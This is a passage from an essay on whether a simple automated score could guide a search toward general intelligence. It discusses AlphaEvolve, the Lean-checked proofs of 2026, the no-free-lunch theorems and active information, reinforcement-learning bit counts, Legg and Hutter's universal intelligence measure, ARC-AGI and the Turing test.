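AlphaEvolve works on problems that need no answer key. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a given size, which meets all five of his conditions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, fill in the details of the system's cycle:

1. A person writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, and supplies a first program, which can be very crude.
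2. The system picks a parent from its database of programs, along with some other past programs, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The system makes the edit and runs the evaluation function on the new program. It can start with easy tests, so as to drop hopeless programs early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the system returns to step 2.

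AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids, of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method needs 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method of this kind that used fewer than 49 and worked in ordinary arithmetic.

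It did so by evolving a program that looked for multiplication methods. The score depended on how few multiplications the program's best method used and on how many of the program's random starts found a method with that few. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the changes took 15 mutations. The evaluator rounded every number in a method to the nearest whole or half number before testing it, to rule out methods that were only approximately right.

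Checking a method with 48 multiplications means testing whether the set of numbers that defines it reproduces 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 target values, each of them 0 or 1. Each value is a sum of 48 terms, so the check involves about 200,000 terms. A computer can add these up in well under a second, but doing so would not help anyone find the method.

Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent.

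AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evaluated candidates in the same way, by running a program and computing a score. It evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines with small language models, and needed millions of samples from them. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of code with much stronger models and needs only thousands of samples. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded and thirteen on which AlphaEvolve did, besides its work on matrices. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performs better with a better language model. Since the method of evaluation stayed the same, most of the improvement came from the part of the system that proposes candidates.

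The intelligence came largely from the language model, which had learned from human writing, as a defender of Deutsch might point out. But premise 3 is about the judge, and this judge has no mathematical ability beyond arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve's later work on matrices shows how much a search can achieve with a good score. For very large matrices, researchers want to lower the exponent, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrix and is 3 for the usual method. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) redesigned the optimisation at the core of the leading approach and refined it with AlphaEvolve. This lowered the best known bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Two months later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered it to 9/4, or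 2.25, a drop about 750 times as large, by starting from identities for multiplying polynomials. Dupont and colleagues had a precise score for the settings of the old approach, but that score could hardly have led them to a different approach. Georgiev and colleagues had come to a similar view, that AlphaEvolve excels at results already within reach of current mathematics but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

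### The proofs of 2026

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, is a far more general verifier than AlphaEvolve's evaluators. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that it tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and results already proved. Lean works the same way in every branch of mathematics, as long as somebody writes the proof out in full detail.

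That used to be a huge job. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers who spent a few spare weekend hours translating pieces of a large proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, uses the term "de Bruijn factor" for the extra length, measured as the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one.

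AI has taken over much of this work and now also produces new mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formulated its results fully in Lean.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from its predicted value. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million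 lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it.

The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They used four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November, before anyone outside knew of the proof. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them. The first was whether the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Alpöge had used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had examined many times. The code also had to compile in full. Dozens of people compiled it, which took about 100 gigabytes of memory.

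The other two tests were for cheating and faulty software. A changed definition or an extra assumption somewhere in the 17 million lines could make a false proof pass. So the checkers restated the Riemann hypothesis in a file that relied only on Mathlib, and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the same. Lean itself could also contain an error, as it had at least once before, so they exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran it through several independently written kernels, the programs that check proofs. One kernel accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

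Mathematicians had been looking for this proof for 167 years. The kernel accepted it in about three minutes, though it can't look for proofs and only applies fixed rules to the steps it receives. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that recognising an ability requires having it.

This is a weaker counterexample for the ability Deutsch cares about most, which is creating explanations. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the proof unreadable to humans. Lean certifies that a theorem is true, but it can't measure whether the proof explains why. It applies the same check to an illuminating one-page proof and to a million lines of brute force, so passing the check is very weak evidence of that ability.

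Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, lacking a direct test of general intelligence may not hold developers back for long, because they could select for skill at AI research instead. But they would still need a definite test of whether the next AI was better, and it would have to measure more than speed or benchmark scores.

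### The people who wrote the question

Lean checks the proof of a dull theorem in the same way as the proof of an interesting one. People chose the Riemann hypothesis and wrote its formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added that statement to Mathlib, along with the theory of the functions it concerns.

AlphaEvolve depends on people in the same way, because they write its evaluators. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks needing manual experiments are outside its scope because no program can score them.

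Writing an evaluator can be quick when the problem is already precise. Georgiev and colleagues, who worked on mathematics, needed at most a few hours to set up a typical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve on their own problems. These experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to write down and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions. They discovered many of the constraints only when they saw what the system did without them.

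Outside mathematics, writing the specification can be as hard as doing the work. Wentworth gives the example of outsourcing part of an app. Tools exist that could prove the code does what he wants, but he thinks stating what he wants in their language would take at least as much work as writing the code. He also says he couldn't write any test of which fridge is best for him by his own long-term values, even with unlimited computing power. He offers this as a problem outside NP, but a commenter rightly replied that it isn't a problem in the complexity-theory sense, because nobody has defined it. P and NP apply to a task only once somebody has turned it into one that a computer could in principle check.

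AI models can also do some of this work. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that a model could write its own tests from plain-language instructions and then search for code that passes them. But its tests may be too easy. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had to write both specifications and code, and some of the specifications were weaker than they should have been. Somebody still has to judge whether the tests capture what the instructions meant.

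Premise 3 is therefore false as a claim about judges in general, because the programs that verified the 48-multiplication method and the Riemann proof could not have found either one. Deutsch can keep a narrower version of it. Each of these verifiers covers one kind of task, and even Lean, the most general, checks only statements that somebody has made exact. A developer could train one model against thousands of verifiers, but each would test it on a problem that somebody else had chosen and specified. None would test whether the model can find a problem worth solving and work out what would count as an answer, which Deutsch considers a large part of general intelligence.

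## How much a fitness function has to know

Lean needs an exact statement of a theorem before it can check a proof. Some critics of evolutionary theory start from a correct theorem and argue for a much broader requirement, that a search succeeds only if it already contains information about the answer, usually in its fitness function. If they are right, a fitness function that led to general intelligence would have to contain most of the answer in advance, and it would hardly matter that simple programs can check difficult proofs.

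### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied searches over a finite set of candidates, each with one of a finite number of possible scores. A search scores one candidate at a time and may use all the scores so far to pick the next. Scoring the same candidate again doesn't count as another try.

They proved that all such searches do equally well on average, provided that the average covers every possible fitness function and gives each the same weight. For any two searches a₁ and a₂, any number of tries m and any list of scores d,

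Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Both sums run over every fitness function f, and P(d | f, m, a) is the chance that search a gets exactly the scores d in its first m tries. The result therefore holds for any measure of success that depends only on those scores, such as the best one found. Averaged over all these functions, a search that always climbs does no better than one that always goes downhill, and neither beats picking candidates at random.

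A small example shows why. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are arranged in a row and each scores 0 or 1, which makes eight possible fitness functions. Two searches each get two tries to find a candidate that scores 1. The fixed search tries A and then B. The flexible search tries A, then the adjacent B if A scored 1 or the more distant C if A scored 0.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed search sees | Flexible search sees |
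|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each search gets each of the four possible results exactly twice and finds a 1 on six of the eight functions. The flexible search does better on the second row of the table and worse on the third.

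Häggström (2005) explains in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* that choosing a fitness function at random from all possible ones is the same as rolling a die separately for each candidate's score. The scores already found then carry no information about the rest. He compares the no-free-lunch theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

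### Why it doesn't bind searches in practice

Now suppose that neighbours tend to have similar scores. In the row of three, this might rule out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, where the score changes at every step. On the six remaining functions, the flexible search finds a 1 five times and the fixed search four times. A 0 at A now makes a 0 at B more likely, so skipping B is the better choice. The flexible search does better without any information about where the 1s are.

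Giving every fitness function the same weight when nobody knows the real one amounts to a strong assumption that scores are disordered. If each of 20 candidates in a row gets one of two scores, there are 1,048,576 possible functions. The score changes at most once along the row in only 40 of them, and most of the others look like a series of coin tosses.

Häggström imagines testing 1,000 pairs of neighbouring candidates and finding that the two scores in each pair are nearly equal, while scores vary widely from pair to pair. Most people would then expect the next pair to have nearly equal scores too. Anyone who gave every possible fitness function equal weight would have to expect the next two scores to be unrelated, whatever the first 1,000 pairs had shown.

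He applies the same reasoning to DNA. If each DNA sequence had a random fitness, changing one letter of a healthy person's genome would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Given how often human DNA mutates, nobody would be alive.

Wolpert and Macready point out that regularity helps only if the search suits it, so someone who knows only that a problem has some structure has no grounds for preferring one search to another. If neighbours tended to have opposite scores, for example, the flexible search would do worse than the fixed one. Local search, which makes small changes and keeps the good ones, suits many real problems because, Häggström argues, similar causes tend to have similar effects. A search that relies on this contains some information about the world, but that information is extremely general, and none of it is about how to build an eye or a mind.

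### Active information

William Dembski and Robert Marks tried to measure how much help a search gets in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). They compared p, the chance that blind search finds the target, with q, the chance that the given search finds it. They defined active information as log₂(q/p), so each bit represents a doubling of the chance.

One of their examples is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. A thief with eight tries has a chance of 8 in 100,000. If he knows that all five digits are even, only 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations are left and his chance is 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times better, so his knowledge is worth log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Misleading information that halves his chance is worth −1 bit. If he believes the digits are all even when they are all odd, he can't succeed.

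Dembski and Marks say that a search can beat blind search only with active information, and that the search does not create this information. They call this principle "conservation of information". In their account, the programmer supplies the active information by building knowledge of the problem into the search. They conclude that nobody should describe evolutionary algorithms as creating new information.

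Some programs need a scorer that already has the answer. In a well-known demonstration, a computer starts from random letters and arrives at the line "Methinks it is like a weasel". The scorer has to compare each attempt with that line, as in the 100-bit puzzle. If it also reports which letters are right, 26 guesses are enough to identify a phrase of any length in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The searcher submits all As, then all Bs, and so on, and any position still unsolved after 26 guesses must hold the one character not yet tried.

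A programmer without such knowledge could try to search for a good search. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) argues that this doesn't avoid the problem, because the difficulty of finding a good search grows exponentially with the active information it needs. A simpler bound from Dembski's later work with Marks and Winston Ewert illustrates the point. The average chance of success over all possible searches is p, so at most a fraction p/q of them can have a chance of q or better. A larger fraction would raise the average above p. For the thief, at most one search in 32 does as well as a search that tries only even digits.

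Dembski and Marks developed this mathematics to support intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of having an intelligent designer. Dembski announced their paper as support for intelligent design in a blog post, *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009). He still applies the principle to the origin of life, for example in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future. Their purpose doesn't make the mathematics wrong, and the p/q bound is plainly right. Their critics instead dispute the claim that the active information has to come from somebody who knows the answer.

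### Information from physics

Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, object that the collection of searches behind the p/q bound includes searches that move towards worse candidates and searches that ignore fitness. A process in which fitter organisms leave more offspring is a very unusual member of that collection, and nobody had to select it from the others.

They illustrate this with an imaginary bug that has a DNA sequence 1,000 letters long. Each letter could change to any of three others, so the sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. At every step the bug compares all the neighbours and moves to the fittest, if it is fitter than the present sequence. If the bug starts from a random sequence, a single step makes it about 3,001 times as likely to be at the fittest of all possible sequences, even if every fitness is random.

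That figure is less impressive than it looks because the bug has to examine 3,001 sequences to take the step. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that blind search would do just as well with 3,001 tries. Dembski and Marks already allow for this, since their formula assigns about 11.6 bits to 3,001 blind tries.

Felsenstein and English have a much better argument about smoothness. In ordinary physics, things far apart usually affect each other only weakly, so the effect of one mutation doesn't depend heavily on every other letter in the genome. Two harmful mutations together will usually do harm, and two helpful ones will often help. This makes nearby sequences similar in fitness. In the smoothest case, the bug can reach the fittest sequence within 49 steps from about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ different starting points. By Dembski and Marks's formula, that amounts to about 356 bits of active information.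 The bug examines roughly 147,000 sequences on the way, but the same number of blind tries would provide only 17 bits. Nearly all the active information in this idealised case therefore comes from the smoothness, and no one had to know the fittest sequence to provide it.

Dembski can still ask who arranged the laws of physics. Felsenstein and English reply that he should ask cosmologists, since biologists study what happens under the laws we have. AI developers can likewise use the regularities of the world without having put them there.

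Developers still have to choose a score, and many scores would lead a search away from general intelligence. Dembski and Marks are right that a useful score must somehow favour the target. But log₂(q/p) measures how much a search improves the chance of success, which can be far more than anyone knew when writing the score. In AlphaEvolve's graph puzzle, for example, the scoring rule and the facts of geometry and arithmetic determine which graph is best, but it takes a search to find it.

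### Turing's sore pupil

Information about the answer has to reach the candidates, even if nobody has to put the answer itself in the score. In his 1950 paper, Turing observed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to memorize, by a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" was a blow. The child would be hit many times before learning the poem.

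The poem's 40 lines contain roughly 1,200 characters, including spaces. Dembski and Marks give 4.05 bits per character for English text when the guesser knows only how common each character is. At that rate, the child would need about 5,000 answers.

Turing's limit of one bit per reward applies when there are two possible verdicts, and a verdict provides a full bit only if both are equally likely. If a candidate passes one time in a hundred, learning whether it passed provides about 0.08 bits on average. When only the exact string scores, a first guess at the hidden 100-bit string provides about 10⁻²⁸ of a bit. Graded scores can provide more than one bit, but a simple search may use little of that information. When the score is the number of correct bits, a search that flips one random bit at a time gains about a fifth of a bit per try.

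### What a population gains in a generation

Natural selection adds information to a species' genes through survival and reproduction. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom only two go on to reproduce. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings, which is 3 bits of selection pressure. A species can't increase the pressure indefinitely, because it dies out if too few children survive. Some of the pressure also has to go toward removing harmful mutations from genes that already work.

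In his 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay worked out how quickly a population could gain information in a simple model. Each genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good positions. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies. If all variation comes from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes through sex, it can gain on the order of √G bits. For a genome with 100 million positions, √G is 10,000.

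Sex lets one child inherit two good mutations that first appeared in different individuals. Without it, the descendants of those individuals compete, and one of the mutations usually disappears unless it arises again in the other line. Mixing also keeps the children different from one another. The number of good positions varies between them by something like √G, much as the number of heads varies when someone tosses a coin G times. Keeping the better half then raises the average by a sizable fraction of that spread.

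MacKay's result is consistent with Turing's limit because a population contains many pupils. If half the animals in a population of one million survive, the pattern of survival can carry up to about a million bits, but this requires half a million deaths in every generation.

The assumption that the benefits of good positions add up strongly favours sex, though. In real organisms, some genes are useful only in combination with others, and mixing can break up combinations that worked. MacKay's √G is therefore best read as what selection can achieve with an unusually helpful fitness function. His model shows that how candidates vary can greatly affect what selection achieves, even when the fitness function stays the same.

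### One bit at the end of a long attempt

Reinforcement learning for language models often works like Turing's pupil. The model writes a long attempt at a problem, and a verifier marks the final answer right or wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates the information in such training by assuming one bit per attempt. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, or about 320,000 bits in total. The same method gives 5.3 million bits for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That is about 660 kilobytes, which is smaller than many phone photographs.

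Assuming pass/fail rewards, these figures are upper limits, because an attempt provides a full bit only when the model has an even chance of success. If it succeeded one time in ten, the 320,000 bits would fall to about 150,000.

The Lab's experiments fit the idea that this training needs to store little information. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion weights, training an addition of only 3 million numbers worked as well as training all the weights. This suggests that the change was small compared with everything the model had already learned, though it doesn't prove that the model absorbed only 320,000 bits.

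Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, provides information much faster. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the maximum at about 16 bits per token (a word or part of a word) early on and about 3 bits for most of the training. On a hard task, a model might write a million tokens before it gets a single pass or fail, while predicting a million tokens of text could provide about 3 million bits.

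The comparison counts only the reward at the end, and it gives the most a model could learn, which may be far more than it does learn. Partial credit could provide more than one bit, though perhaps only a few that a model can use. Bits also differ in value, since many of those in pretraining concern details such as the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, while a pass or fail is always about the task.

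The success of reinforcement learning is rather puzzling given how few bits the rewards provide. The bit count limits how much information the rewards can add, but a small amount of information can make a large difference to what a system does, especially if the system already has most of the necessary skills. The count therefore doesn't establish a common response to the puzzle, described in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour already present in the pretrained model. It does rule out the possibility that a few million pass/fail marks supplied most of what a large language model knows.

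### A simple reward and a complicated policy

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) illustrates the difference between a score and what it selects. It considers policies that specify one of m actions in each of n situations, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If every possible environment is equally likely, each policy has the same chance of being the best. Knowing which policy is best therefore provides n·log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

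With 1,000 situations and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. The figure is the same for every reward that isn't constant, including one that gives 1 point in a single situation and nothing elsewhere. Such a reward takes one line to write down. The 2,000 bits come from the environment, because the best policy depends on where each action leads.

The assumption about environments resembles the one behind the no-free-lunch theorem, and it makes the policy as hard to predict as possible. In a more regular world, knowing the best action in one situation would help predict the best action in others, so the policy would contain less information, but the reward would still not need to contain the policy.

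A learner that received only one pass/fail mark per attempt would need at least 2,000 attempts on average to get those 2,000 bits into its policy, and far more if it nearly always failed. Repeating human evolution on a computer would take vastly more evaluations. A score can therefore be much simpler than what it selects, but only if the search can run enough evaluations and the score leads it in the right direction.

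## Whether general intelligence can be written down as a test

Premise 2 of Deutsch's argument requires a score that tracks general intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one that fits on a single line. They collected experts' definitions of intelligence, looked for what the definitions had in common, and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

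### A one-line definition

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Almost any game or test fits this form. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

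The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the average total reward the agent collects in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

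There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best bet. An IQ test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Answering 58 would be a worse guess about how the world usually works.

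A toy version with three games and two buttons, A and B, shows what the formula rewards. Legg and Hutter describe the second and third games.

- **Steady.** Pressing A earns 1/2 in round 1, 1/4 in round 2, 1/8 in round 3 and so on. Pressing B earns nothing.
- **Alternation.** The rewards shrink in the same way, but the agent earns them only by pressing a different button from last time. The first press earns nothing.
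- **Slide.** Pressing A means resting at the bottom of a playground slide, which earns a sixteenth of the Steady reward for that round. Pressing B means climbing, which earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and earns the full reward whatever it presses.

The repeater always presses A. The alternator presses B, A, B, A and so on. The learner presses A once and gets 1/2, 0 or 1/32, which identifies the game. It then plays that game as well as possible. Suppose the shortest programs for the games are 3, 4 and 6 bits long.

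| Game | Weight | Repeater | Alternator | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1/8 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Alternation | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/3 | 19/96 |
| Weighted total | | 0.126 | 0.078 | 0.159 |

The learner does worse than the alternator on the slide because it wastes its first press, but it scores higher overall because it adapts. The definition thus separates general ability from narrow skill. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would get a very low score. Chess is only one environment with a small weight, so a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher than Deep Blue.

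### Why nobody can compute it

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine. In another language, the program for Alternation might take 3 bits and the one for Steady 4. The repeater's total would then fall to 0.063 and the alternator's would rise to 0.089, putting the alternator ahead of the repeater. The learner would still score highest, with 0.128.

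Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of machine can change the ranking and that nobody has found an elegant way to make that choice. They expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. The weights that two machines give an environment can differ only by a limited factor, because a translation program can convert one machine's programs into the other's. But even a 100-bit translator allows a factor of up to 2^100.

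The other difficulty is that K can't be computed. To be certain that a 6-bit program is the shortest for the slide, someone would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those might run for a very long time without producing anything, and Turing's halting result means there is no general method for determining which will eventually finish.

A tester can still approximate the measure. Legg and Hutter suggest randomly generating short programs as environments, running the agent in each, and adding up its weighted scores. Legg and Veness built a prototype and used it to compare several artificial agents, but they caution in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test this way is "not straightforward".

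Such a score could guide a search. It comes in degrees, and the scorer needs no intelligence because it only runs small games and adds up the rewards. If the score also tracked general intelligence, Deutsch's argument would fail.

That is doubtful. In the toy case, the two simplest games supply 98 per cent of the learner's total, and a search guided by the full measure would likewise spend a long time selecting for skill at tiny games. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. A measure on which people might do badly could still be a good definition of something, but a search for human-like generality would need a different measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging decisions across many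 environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights, without which the formula does not specify which environments matter.

### Learning something new

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a chess program that needed a hundred million practice games to reach a certain level is less intelligent than a child who reached it in a thousand. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data.

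Chollet built a test called ARC-AGI on this idea, and a foundation he co-founded now runs it. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the left grid into the right one in every pair, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks use no language and require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

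The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, has at most seven kinds of action, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions needed by people new to the game by the number the player takes, then squares the result, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing. If a good human player needs 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI gets 25 per cent for that level, and if it needs 100 it gets 1 per cent.

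| Version | Released | An early result | A later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% in the 2020 contest | 96.0% by early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% in the 2025 contest | 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% at launch | 81.2% or 100% in December 2026, depending on the setup |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the 96.0 per cent score for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Faisal (2026) reports the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are harder to achieve than they look next to the 96.0 per cent.

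Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. The best verified score in July was 7.78 per cent, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9 per cent for a new OpenAI model, which used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels.

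That figure requires a "provider adapter", software that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar increase for an older model after its engineers let it retain its reasoning and condense long histories. By December, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent without, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 per cent. So the score measures a model together with its software. Scores with the adapter seem fairer to compare with people's, because people also remember their reasoning between moves.

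*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which each agent forms a hypothesis about the rules of a game, tests it with a short burst of actions, and keeps a file of confirmed rules and a separate record of ideas it has ruled out. This looks rather like the guessing and criticising that Deutsch takes from Popper. However, the designers of each game have already decided what counts as winning, though they don't tell the player.

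### Can ARC steer a search?

General intelligence has already been written down as a test on a small scale, in the ARC tasks. ARC Prize gave an award to SOAR, an evolutionary system in which a language model writes programs to solve these tasks and then trains on the record of its search. SOAR solved up to 52 per cent of the first version of ARC. Each candidate program is easy to score because the examples in a task show what the program should produce.

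SOAR searches for solutions to puzzles, whereas Deutsch's argument concerns a search for a general intelligence. The foundation describes how developers could use ARC in a search closer to the one Deutsch discusses. A model generates more tasks of the same kind, solves them, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the successful reasoning, and repeats this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites a run in which Gemini 3 used the right colours for ARC's number codes without being told that the puzzle came from ARC or which number stood for which colour.

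Selecting candidates on a fixed set of games is a problem for Chollet's definition, which is about skills that are new to the system. Suppose a search tests a million candidates on the same 50 games and keeps the fastest learners. Each candidate meets the games for the first time, but its ancestors were selected on them, and it may inherit habits that happen to suit those games. The measured efficiency goes up without any gain on other games.

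So the search would need a steady supply of new games, which take a lot of work to make. The foundation set up a small game studio, which produced 135 games, and found that thinking of a game was often harder than programming it. It tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. It also checked for novelty mechanically, treating two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

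A defender of Deutsch could say that the test still depends on human intelligence, because the scoring program only counts actions and people have to invent the games. That's partly right, but inventing a game is much easier than building an AGI, and the designers did not need to know how a mind works. The defender would also have to explain why games of this kind must always stop being useful before the search reaches its goal.

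### Five minutes with a stranger

The Turing test avoids the question of which tasks to include by letting a person ask anything. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it in its standard form. An interrogator spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were psychology undergraduates and paid online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 of these games.

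Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, instead of the real person, 73 per cent of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that the researchers included to check that interrogators were paying attention, 23 per cent of the time.

GPT-4.5 scored its 73 per cent when instructed to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes very short messages, uses some slang, leaves out full stops and apostrophes, and doesn't know much about the world. Without that persona, the same model, with the same ability to reason, scored 36 per cent. Deutsch had predicted in 2019 that a score based on fooling volunteers would reward this kind of thing.

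Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, since it has to seem more human than an actual person in the next window. That does take considerable skill, but only 12 per cent of interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent of games included small talk. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it was rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Legg and Hutter mention an earlier contest in which a judge took a woman for a machine because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

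Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, and that in 1950 a lack of intelligence was the most obvious obstacle to a machine seeming human. As a fitness function, the test would give graded scores and be cheap to run with enough volunteers. After a certain point, though, the search would select for candidates that hide what they know.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

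Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, meaning how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. They needed the concept because nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly and check a questionnaire against it.

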